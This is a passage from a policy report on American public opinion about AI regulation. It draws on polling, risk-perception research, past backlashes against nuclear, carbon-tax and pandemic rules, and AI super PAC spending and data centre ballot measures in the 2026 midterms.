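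Distrust of the government is also tied to who runs it. In the Pew survey, more Democrats than Republicans doubted that the government could regulate AI, although Democrats are more likely to say that AI is moving too fast. With a Republican in the White House, some Democrats may want strict rules but expect the government to write bad ones. The pattern could reverse under a Democratic president, so these answers may not reflect settled views about regulation.

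A sense of personal control matters too, though less is known about whether it raises or lowers support for AI safety measures. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about the AP-NORC poll, feared that self-driving trucks would take his job and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Someone in that position could want the government to step in because he cannot protect himself, or he could equally conclude that nobody can do anything and lose interest.

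### Agreeing with a measure and voting on it

Answers to a question about AI are also a poor guide to its salience, the weight an issue has in people's attention and votes. The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI as a top issue.

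These three numbers are enough to estimate how closely belief and priority went together in the same people:

| Share of all voters | AI a top-two issue | AI not a top-two issue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7 percent of voters who expected AI to kill everyone put it in their top two (2 ÷ 27), against about 5 percent of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). The correlation between the two answers is about .04, and it could not have been higher than about .42 because so few voters picked AI. Because the published figures are rounded, the true value could be anywhere from roughly −.07 to .15. Even at the top of that range, expecting AI to kill everyone barely predicts whether a voter treats it as a priority.

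Voters who don't pick AI as a top issue may still care about it. A voter who has two picks and is worried about rent and a sick parent may use both on those concerns. Others may consider extinction likely but far off, or think that no candidate could do anything about it.

AI also has low salience in other surveys, whichever format they use. It came last among 13 issues put to 1,502 registered voters in September 2026, according to Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, though half of them said AI was moving too fast. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician known for clashing with the AI industry, who had reason to want AI to rank higher.

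Gallup asks Americans an open question about what the country's most important problem is. In the autumn 2026 figures in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 26 percent named the government and 17 percent the cost of living. One percent gave an answer about computers or technology, 1 percent named the environment or climate change, and fewer than half a percent named disease. Climate change outranks AI in most polls about threats, often by a wide margin, but here both are at 1 percent. That is about ten people in a normal Gallup sample, too few to show which ranks higher. Decades of climate campaigning have produced wide concern about the climate without making it many people's first answer.

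Voters also put the economy ahead of AI in the November midterm elections. Hartig's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 84 percent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) describes a Gallup survey in which the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites an AP-NORC survey in which living costs also ranked well ahead of AI. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that on election day about 40 percent of voters named the economy as the top issue and about 30 percent the state of democracy, leaving about 30 percent for all other issues, including immigration and AI.

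Worry about AI can still affect votes through these larger issues, since a voter who fears losing work to AI may tell pollsters that their main concern is "the economy". Jain and colleagues expect salience to rise mainly if people feel the effects in their own lives. They point out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two they describe as most exposed to AI. Jain also compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that Americans disliked the idea of ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, but not how much ending it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. The comparison is suggestive, but abortion had already organised voters on both sides for decades, which AI has not done.

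### What makes people want the government to act

Campaigners who want the public to give AI higher priority usually try to convince people that the danger is larger than they think. Friedman's 2017 study of 100 hazards names campaigns on AI, climate change and pandemics as examples of efforts that assume voters would give a problem higher priority if they understood how much harm it could do. The study gives a reason to doubt that underestimating the harm is the main obstacle.

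The study was designed to test that assumption. Many surveys ask only how much a risk worries people, and Friedman argues that the answers don't show what people believe about the danger or what they want done about it. About half of Americans tell pollsters they worry that a relative will die in a terrorist attack, yet most also call an attack unlikely in the short run, and few name terrorism as the country's main problem. The survey therefore asked factual questions, such as which hazard kills more people, separately from questions about value judgments and preferences for federal spending.

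Mistakes about how many people each hazard kills explained little of respondents' spending priorities. Perceived and actual deaths correlated at .82 across the hazards, but respondents gave perceived deaths little weight when deciding where money should go. Terrorism was the clearest example, ranking 51st for deadliness, about level with bicycle accidents and tornadoes, but third for spending. Respondents also thought it more unfair to its victims than any hazard except child abuse, and more clearly the government's job to prevent than any except nuclear war. These findings held across party, education and other demographic differences.

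The three-factor model from that study predicted a priority score of 0.25 for AI. AI scored 0.17 for harm done in the past year, and raising that to the average of 0.50 would lift its predicted priority by 0.287 × 0.33, or about 0.09. Raising its unfairness score from 0.26 to the average would add about 0.11, and raising its government responsibility score from 0.39 to climate change's 0.65 would add about 0.10. All three changes together would bring AI's priority score to about 0.56, close to climate change's 0.59. Raising perceived harm to the average would by itself close less than a third of the gap between AI's predicted score and climate change's score.

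These calculations treat correlations as cause and effect, but people may want the government to act for some other reason and then call the hazard unfair to justify it. A campaign about future harm might also do better, because the larger model gives weight to the expectation that a hazard will get worse.

Opinion on the government's role has probably changed most since 2017. That year, AI lost 61 percent of its comparisons with other hazards on government responsibility. In AP-NORC's more recent poll, about 80 percent wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. The two questions are not equivalent, because AP-NORC's respondents could rate every goal a high priority. But if the newer figure reflects a real shift, opinion has changed on one of the two judgments that best predicted spending priorities.

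People may see unfairness more easily when a company replaces a worker with software, or a criminal defrauds someone with a cloned voice, than when AI threatens all of humanity. This may partly explain why messages about jobs did better than messages about extinction in the test described earlier, though the researchers did not ask about fairness.

### People who expect the end of the world

Matthew Billet, a social psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, and three colleagues studied the people one might expect to care most about catastrophe. They ran six pilot studies with 2,079 Americans and Canadians, then a preregistered study of 1,409 people. According to DW's account of the results, *American apocalypse* (2026), about one American in three thinks of the end of the world as personal and imminent.

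The researchers asked people how near the end of the world felt, whether humans or a divine or cosmic power would cause it, how much control they felt they had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. They also asked about five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical (including nuclear war), societal (including pandemics) and technological (including AI).

As the paradigm predicts, people who expected the world to end in their lifetime saw these risks as more severe, feared them more and were more willing to make sacrifices to prevent them. But the link depended on what people thought would cause the end. Those who thought God would bring it about to fulfil prophecy were less willing to make such sacrifices. People who thought there was no collective future were also less likely to support policies that require everyone to contribute, such as higher taxes to cut carbon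 emissions. Those who expected a utopia afterwards, and a personal role in bringing it about, found the threats easier to tolerate.

Two people can be equally sure that catastrophe is coming and want opposite things from the government, depending on whether they think anyone can prevent it. For AI, the worry is that people who see the technology as unstoppable will give up on rules. The Future of Life Institute found little sign of this in 2025. A majority of Americans expected someone to develop superhuman AI, and large majorities still wanted safeguards. However, respondents were only saying what they would support, without having to pay for it.

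The same limit applies to Billet's results, since people who say in a survey that they would pay don't have to. The results are also correlations, and anxious people may be more inclined both to expect the apocalypse and to want protection from it. The survey grouped AI with disinformation, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to fear of AI in particular. Still, they suggest that a warning about AI is more likely to win support for costly rules if it also gives people a reason to think the rules would work.

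## Support and backlash in nuclear, climate and pandemic policy

Pollsters can ask Americans whether they want AI safety measures, but not yet how they feel after years of living under strict ones. Governments have already restricted reactors, taxed carbon and closed schools, so the history of nuclear, climate and pandemic policy can show what happens to public support once a measure becomes a burden.

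### A meltdown that killed nobody

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps that fed water to the steam generators failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure but stuck open, while the control room instruments indicated that it had closed. The operators had no gauge that showed whether water covered the core. They cut back the emergency cooling water because they thought the system was filling up, and the core overheated and partly melted.

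The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, puts the average dose to the two million people in the area at about 1 millirem, a sixth of a chest X-ray, in the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. Regulators usually assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold, at about 5 deaths for every 10,000 people who each receive 1,000 millirem (1 rem). On that assumption, the expected toll is

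2,000,000 people × 0.001 rem × 5 ÷ 10,000 = 1 death

No study could detect one extra death in a population where several hundred thousand people will die of cancer anyway. The main health effect seems to have been mental distress, which for most people did not last.

The political effect was much larger. The NRC stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, overhauled operator training and required plants to report significant events immediately. The industry set up its own body to police safety. The Richmond Fed's *Nuclear Reactions* describes how orders for new reactors dwindled to zero, although rising electricity prices had already led to closer scrutiny of utilities' construction spending.

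Three Mile Island is the standard example of a signal event. People saw it as a warning of worse accidents because it showed that trained staff could misread their own reactor. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a plant on the verge of a meltdown, had opened 12 days before and given many Americans a picture of what could follow.

### How a risk grows or shrinks as people pass it on

Slovic and seven colleagues later tried to explain why some accidents have effects far beyond their physical harm. In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), they compared society to a stereo receiver, which strengthens some signals and filters out others. Scientists, regulators, journalists, campaigners and friends receive information about a hazard, change it and pass it on. They called this process the social amplification of risk, although it can shrink a risk as well as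 enlarge it.

The first stage is the flow of information. Heavy coverage can raise fear even when it is accurate, because it reminds people of earlier failures. Disputes between experts make people doubt that anyone understands the danger. Drama and symbols can also raise fear. During the accident, reports that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor within two days frightened people far from Pennsylvania. Reassurance may not undo this fear, and the physicist Alvin Weinberg remarked that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

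In the second stage, people respond to the risk, and their responses have further consequences. Political groups take sides, places acquire a stigma, and the damage spreads from the company at fault to its industry and sometimes to other technologies. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than 25 percent. Responses can also increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation.

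Underreaction to serious risks is just as common. Kasperson and colleagues cite radon in homes, smoking and driving without a seat belt, all well-documented dangers in which the public took little interest. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) applies the framework to the opposite case, minor radiation exposures that cause great public concern.

The framework is better at describing such cases than predicting them. Kasperson and colleagues, who created it, called it "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict which hazards people would amplify. A critic at the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, objects that it is unclear whether amplification means more noise about a risk or an increase in the risk itself. This problem is hard to resolve because Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk which society then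 distorts. Without a baseline, an observer can call almost any reaction amplified after the fact.

### What stricter rules did to the price of reactors

Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes how American reactors became slower and more expensive to build. Plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build and cost roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity. By the late 1970s, construction routinely took 150 to 200 months, and plants completed after Three Mile Island cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt. These are "overnight" costs, which exclude interest during construction.

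Many reactors were half-built when the accident happened. Their median cost was 2.8 times that of reactors finished earlier, and they took 2.2 times as long to build. According to the AEI version of the article, the best-documented reason is that regulators applied new safety requirements to plants already under construction.

But costs were rising long before 1979. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a government estimate that they rose by 15 to 20 percent between March 1967 and March 1968 alone. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that costs rose by 190 percent among the 48 reactors started from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident. The factor of 2.8 therefore probably reflects both the accident and the earlier trend.

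Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected data on 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose much less in many of these countries than in the United States and sometimes fell, so Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear technology does not inevitably get more expensive. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, accused them of ignoring problems with the French data and of using a misleading measure, overnight costs, which leave out interest.

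The objection weakens the comparison with France, but it does not show that the American delays cost less. If a builder borrows the same sum at the end of every year at 10 percent interest, interest adds about 22 percent to the amount borrowed when construction takes 5 years and about 78 percent when it takes 12. Overnight costs exclude interest, so they understate how much delay raised the price.

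The political split in this dispute is also odd. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* complains that progressive supporters of nuclear power now deny that regulation raised its cost much, while opponents insist that it did. The institute, which Nordhaus co-founded, favours nuclear power and blames regulation for raising its cost.

### The case that the rules went too far

President Trump adopted that view in *Executive Order 14300* (2025). Between 1954 and 1978, the United States authorised 133 civilian reactors that were later completed. Only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. Trump accused the NRC of trying to "insulate Americans from the most remote risks" while ignoring the drawbacks of such caution, including pollution from the fuels burned instead. The order gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide whether to approve a new reactor,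 and requires it to reconsider the assumption that no dose of radiation is safe.

The argument about pollution is strong, because coal kills people. Blaming the NRC for the missing reactors is less convincing, because it can't license reactors that no one has ordered. The no-safe-dose assumption doesn't explain the alarm over Three Mile Island in 1979 either, because even under that assumption the accident's expected toll is about one death.

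In July 2026, the NRC proposed to drop a principle it had enforced for 50 years, which requires plants and hospitals to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits. In McDermott (2026), *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, radiation protection expert Kathryn Higley said that a worker who puts on full protective gear to avoid a small dose moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress, which could be more harmful than the radiation. She also pointed out that workers' average doses have been far below the legal cap with the principle in place, and that the American cap is higher than the one international experts recommend. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said that the principle already allows trade-offs and that the NRC should improve it. The proposal was still pending when Brumfiel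 (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, covered it in late August.

This backlash came from Trump and the industry, who want more electricity, partly for AI data centres. No mass movement demanded looser radiation limits. Public support for nuclear power has nevertheless grown. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* put it at 61 percent in 2025, compared with 57 percent in 1994 and a peak of 62 percent in 2010. Opponents were in the majority only in 2016, when petrol was cheap. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that a record 46 percent of Americans wanted more emphasis on nuclear power.

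People remain warier of living near a reactor, as the trend tables from Gallup (2026) show:

| A nuclear plant in your area | 2001 | 2005 | 2007 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour | 34% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
| Oppose | 63% | 63% | 59% | 53% |

In Gallup's 2025 and 2026 surveys, 61 percent of Americans favoured nuclear power and 45 percent favoured a plant nearby. If opinion changed little between the two surveys, at least 16 percent favour nuclear power but not a plant nearby.

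ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026), a survey by a climate campaign group, found that worries about safety and waste had generally eased since 2018 and that cost was now the main concern. The parties are also closer on nuclear power than on other energy sources. The Pew Research Center found that 69 percent of Republicans and 52 percent of Democrats favoured expanding it, and the Democratic figure had risen by 15 points since 2020. Yet in the 2013 study described earlier, people still gave nuclear power the highest dread rating of 30 hazards. The respondents differed, but the results suggest that people can accept a technology for its benefits without ceasing to dread it.

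### A slow threat and a visible tax

Climate change had the opposite problem. Experts thought it serious, but few people dreaded it. Elke Weber, who developed the finite pool of worry, explained why in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), a paper with the subtitle "Why Global Warming Does Not Scare Us (Yet)". Weber argued that people act on a risk when it worries them, and that worry comes more readily from experience than from statistics. Few people in rich countries had experienced harm that they attributed to global warming. A gradual rise in temperature also sounds like ordinary weather, which people feel they know and can adapt to, perhaps by moving somewhere cooler. On the psychometric map, climate change seemed both familiar and controllable. Weber cautioned against simply scaring people, because fear of one danger might displace fear of others,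 and worried people often take a single step and then stop.

The "yet" in the subtitle has proved partly right. By 2024, 76 percent of people in The Elders' five-country poll called climate change a significant threat. In the United States, however, concern grew mostly among Democrats. Pew surveys found that the share of Democrats who considered climate change a major threat rose from 58 to 78 percent in the decade to 2022, while the share of Republicans rose only from 22 to 23 percent. More extreme weather cannot easily explain that difference, since people in both parties experienced it.

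Concern about climate change has also been a poor guide to whether people will pay to limit it. France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 at €7 per tonne of carbon dioxide and had raised it to €44.60 by 2018. The next increase, in January 2019, would have added 6.5 cents to a litre of diesel and 2.9 cents to a litre of petrol. In November 2018, about 280,000 people in yellow safety vests blocked roads and roundabouts. Many needed a car where they lived, and they resented paying more just after President Macron had abolished the wealth tax. The government cancelled the increase within three weeks, and the rate stayed frozen.

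Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre surveyed about 3,000 French people a few months later for *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (2022). They described a higher carbon tax that would return its revenue to every adult in equal payments of €110 a year. Household data implied that about 70 percent of households would gain money, but only 14 percent of respondents expected to. About 70 percent of respondents rejected the plan, and most thought it would hurt the poor more than the rich and do little for the environment. When Douenne and Fabre gave respondents accurate information about the policy, those who opposed the tax tended to discount the favorable parts.

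Canada has tried such payments. Its charge on fuel started at C$20 per tonne in 2019 and reached C$80 in 2024, about 17.6 cents on a litre of petrol. Most of the money went back to households, with a family of four in Ontario receiving C$1,120 a year. Matto Mildenberger and colleagues found in *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (2022) that many Canadians did not know about the rebate or underestimated it, and that telling them the true amount may have deepened the division between parties. The Conservatives campaigned to "axe the tax". When Mark Carney became the Liberal prime minister in March 2025, one of his first acts was to cut the consumer charge to zero. He kept the separate carbon price on large industrial emitters, which is less visible to consumers.

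Carbon pricing sometimes survives a public vote. Voters in Washington State rejected carbon taxes or fees in 2016 and 2018, but their legislature then passed a system that makes large polluters buy permits. Opponents blamed it for higher petrol prices and forced a referendum on repeal in 2024, but 62 percent of voters chose to keep it. By then, revenue from the permits was already paying for public transport and other projects that repeal would have cut.

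### COVID-19, from fear to restrictions on health officials

COVID-19 was initially high in both dread and unfamiliarity because it was new and invisible, experts disagreed about it, and it could kill large numbers of people. In July 2020, Pew found that about two thirds of Americans considered it a major threat to the population's health. By February 2024, the share had fallen to 20 percent. Familiarity cannot explain the whole decline, because vaccines and past infections had also made the virus less deadly.

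People's behaviour changed more unevenly. Anna Petherick and colleagues (2021) analysed surveys from 14 countries between March and December 2020 in *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours and hypothesized pandemic fatigue*. Physical distancing declined after the spring and later partly recovered, while mask wearing, which is less disruptive, kept rising. A general loss of fear should have weakened both, so people seem to have been responding largely to how disruptive each precaution was.

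Democrats and Republicans were already divided over Covid-19 by July 2020, when 85 percent of Democrats and 46 percent of Republicans called the virus a major threat in a Pew survey. Trust in experts fell later, with the share of Americans who had a great deal of confidence in medical scientists dropping from 40 percent in November 2020 to 29 percent in December 2021. Officials contributed to this decline, most famously by advising the public against masks in early 2020 and then reversing the advice.

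State legislators then began to limit what health officials could do in the next emergency. By September 2021, journalists at Kaiser Health News had counted at least 26 states with new laws restricting public health powers. Some banned mask mandates, and others let legislators overturn health orders. In May 2021, Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution so that a governor's emergency declaration expires after 21 days, rather than 90, unless the legislature extends it.

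Legislatures enacted these laws while the danger continued, as COVID-19 killed more Americans in 2021 than in 2020. The laws are not proof that most people had turned against the measures, because Republican legislatures passed most of them, and a legislature can go further than its voters want.

### The public as a thermostat

Support can fall after a measure passes even if nobody regrets it. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien described the mechanism in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), which examined American opinion on government spending. A thermostat calls for heat when the room is colder than its setting and stops when the room warms up. Likewise, a person's wish for more of a policy is the gap between the level they want and the level they have:

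desire for more = preferred level − current level

Suppose rules on some technology can range in strictness from 0 to 100, and 100 people have these preferences:

| Preferred strictness | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10 | 20 | 30 | 25 | 15 |

Of 100 people, 90 want stricter rules when the strictness level is 20. After the government raises the level to 60, only 40 want stricter rules and 60 want looser ones. A newspaper could report that support had collapsed, though each person's preferred level is the same as before.

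A referendum on repeal would give a different result. If people vote for whichever level is closer to their own preference, 30 people would vote to return to 20 and 70 would vote to keep the rules at 60. Now suppose there is a true backlash, and the 30 people in the middle come to want a level of 30 instead of 50. The poll would still show 40 people wanting stricter rules and 60 wanting looser ones, but repeal would win by 60 to 40. The usual question, whether there should be more or less regulation, doesn't distinguish the two situations. Pollsters need to ask whether people would restore the old rules, as Washington did in 2024.

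The thermostatic model requires people to notice what the government has done, and Wlezien tested it on spending, which is easier to follow than technical rules. Recent opinion on energy fits the model only in part. Between 2021 and 2026, the share of Americans who wanted more emphasis on wind power fell by 11 points, which looks like a thermostatic response to the large clean energy subsidies of 2022. But by 2026 the Trump administration was cutting support for wind, which should have pushed the figure back up. Republicans' preference for wind and solar had fallen to its lowest point in Gallup's series, so party loyalty probably mattered more than the level of government support.

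For AI, the model predicts that today's large majorities for regulation will shrink as soon as Congress passes a serious law. The 64 percent of Americans who say AI is developing too fast are judging the present pace, and some would be satisfied with a modest slowdown, so a fall in that figure after a law passed would not show that the law was unpopular.

### What the backlashes have in common

Visible cost best explains which measures failed. Canada dropped the charge that drivers noticed and kept the one that factories paid. American reactor rules were expensive, but households paid for them indirectly, through their electricity bills, and the rules lasted for decades. On this evidence, testing requirements and liability for AI companies should survive more easily than measures that take away a product. About half of American adults use chatbots, and they would notice a rule that disabled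 or weakened those chatbots as readily as drivers notice a fuel tax. A pause on developing new systems would fall in between, because people would lose only products they have not yet had. The nuclear rules were most expensive for half-built plants, which suggests announcing AI standards before companies train the systems that must meet them.

People also turn on precautions when the expected harm fails to appear. In 1976, the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, then stopped because the vaccine seemed to cause a rare paralysing illness. Successful AI safety measures would have the same problem, because the public can't see the accidents they prevent. Campaigners who predict a catastrophe by a certain date take a further risk, since the date may pass without one. This reaction was a smaller factor with COVID-19, where the harm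 did appear, although nobody could see the deaths that the restrictions had prevented.

The French survey and the Canadian study both suggest that accurate figures do little to persuade people who distrust the source. If the same is true of AI, the government would struggle to convince Americans that its rules were cheap or effective, however good the evidence, because most of them doubt it can regulate the technology. Giving the work to an independent body might help, though independent health officials also became targets during the pandemic.

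Party division determined who led the resistance in Canada and in American states during the pandemic, while the small gap between the parties on nuclear power has helped its revival. Majorities in both American parties favour AI safety standards, but Democrats are far more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious. COVID-19 became a partisan issue within months, so agreement in polls about AI may not last once one party writes rules that the other must follow.

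These three histories cannot establish a rule. This report includes them because pollsters compare the same threats with AI, and their well-known backlashes make backlash look more inevitable than it is. Four conditions, each present or absent, give 16 combinations, and three cases can cover at most three of them. The conditions also tend to occur together, so nobody can say whether Canada's fuel charge would have survived at the same price with friendlier parties. Voters in Washington State kept its permit system even though it added a cost at the pump and faced a partisan campaign.

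Some strict measures, such as the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, have met almost no public resistance. Kasperson and colleagues listed the news that these chemicals were destroying the ozone layer as an event likely to alarm people. Governments agreed to phase them out from 1987, manufacturers found substitutes, and people went on buying refrigerators.

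## AI in elections, lobbying and local disputes, 2025 to 2026

Americans have recently opposed AI, mostly by voting against data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Meanwhile, technology investors, some AI executives and President Trump have opposed AI safety measures. Both kinds of opposition featured in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress.

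### AI on the campaign trail

*A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites a count of more than 130 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats ran advertisements attacking technology companies or data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and beat him by about five points. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews unseated Senator Darline Graham after nicknaming her "Data Center Darline". Gina Hinojosa defeated the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, after promising to halt approvals of new data centres.

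It is harder to tell whether these attacks won votes, because the poll results differ widely. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares three of the surveys in this table. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports the fourth, which the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan described after the election.

| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centres were a "crucial" or "major" factor in the vote for Congress | 56% |
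| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were a "crucial" factor | About 25% |
| TrueDot.ai, 29 October | Data centres were the most important issue | 3%, 14th of 15 issues |
| Buchanan's post-election poll | AI drove the vote | 1%, last |

TrueDot also ran an experiment that explains part of the spread. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked "how much" only if they said yes. In that half, 33 percent said data centres had influenced them. Many people apparently say an issue influenced them when asked how much it did, but not when first asked whether it did. Reducing NBC's 56 percent in the same proportion would give about 32 percent, though the two polls' answer options differ.

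OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and had reason to welcome a low figure. But random assignment protects the comparison between the two halves, and an NBC poll before the election also found that 3 percent considered AI data centres the most important issue.

Hashim (2026), who writes for the AI policy newsletter Transformer, concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. Hashim wants strong AI laws and would gain from the opposite conclusion, which makes the judgement more credible. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), in Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, goes further, arguing that 3 percent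 is a lot for an issue that nobody would have named in 2024. It adds that voters who blamed data centres for their power bills may have told pollsters that their main concern was the cost of living.

That last argument is plausible but difficult to test, since prices would have angered voters even without data centres. In the NBC exit poll, 90 percent called government corruption a crucial or major factor and 89 percent said the same of the cost of living. Reason also concedes that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, so the attacks no longer set Democrats apart. Another possibility is that candidates in difficult races were the most likely to try the theme.

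### What the campaign money bought

Most of the AI industry's campaign money went through super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The two dominant networks were Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

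The table combines Stan's figures with those in White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, over $8.1m against Alex Bores; Public First, about $15m for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future, $4.1m to $4.8m for Graham | Graham lost |
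| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $0.5m for Laurie Buckhout in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger AI rules, $0.6m against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $0.6m against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $1m for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $0.3m for Pete Ricketts in the primary | Ricketts won |

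More than a quarter of the AI money went to the New York primary. Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent heavily to make an example of him. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores later said the spending had helped "elevate the issue of AI".

The industry group Leading the Future did badly in the few competitive races it entered, as Hashim says, but the claim that safety groups "won big" is wrong. Public First, a safety group, lost the race it spent the most on and had mixed results elsewhere. Stan cites a *Fortune* tally showing that most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races. Democrats won Senate seats in Kansas and Texas that year, and a candidate's party probably mattered far more than which AI network had paid for the advertisements.

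White's larger totals are easy to misread for a similar reason. In the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million of that $74.7 million on the Ohio Senate race, which leaves about $11 million for the other eight defeats.

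Even the AI industry's many victories prove little, because its super PACs mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed election filings and found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

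The AI industry's ability to frighten legislators has probably declined. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million but reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026 (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Records in office are no better a guide than donations. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication (87 percent) were AI "boosters". Judging whether this hurt them would require the share of boosters among House Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also about 87 percent, being a booster probably made no difference.

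### Wilmington, Ohio, and 46 other votes

Data centres did decide votes where they were on the ballot. In February 2026, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centres. Residents gathered enough signatures to force a vote on all four rezonings. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but in November voters still overturned all four, with about 80 percent against.

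Wilmington's residents were no longer trying to stop a particular project, so they may have wanted to keep out the next developer or to rebuke the council for deciding without them. TrueDot's national survey suggests the second motive is common, because 28 percent of voters said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23 percent who cited the data centres.

Lundry built a tracker of such measures and counted 47 in ten states, of which 46 went to the side that wanted restrictions. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 40 of 41 for the elections site Ballotpedia. Both found the same exception, in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75 percent of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring reviews and hearings for large industrial projects. Lundry's averages show how much depended on the type of measure:

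| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on tax breaks for very large data centres | 1 | 87% |
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Planning procedure that does not mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

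Lundry thinks voters reject a data centre they can picture. Polls about AI show a similar pattern, in which people seem to fear definite harms more than abstract ones. But the procedural measures also differed in what they proposed. One required a township to adopt zoning, which some rural voters dislike whatever its purpose.

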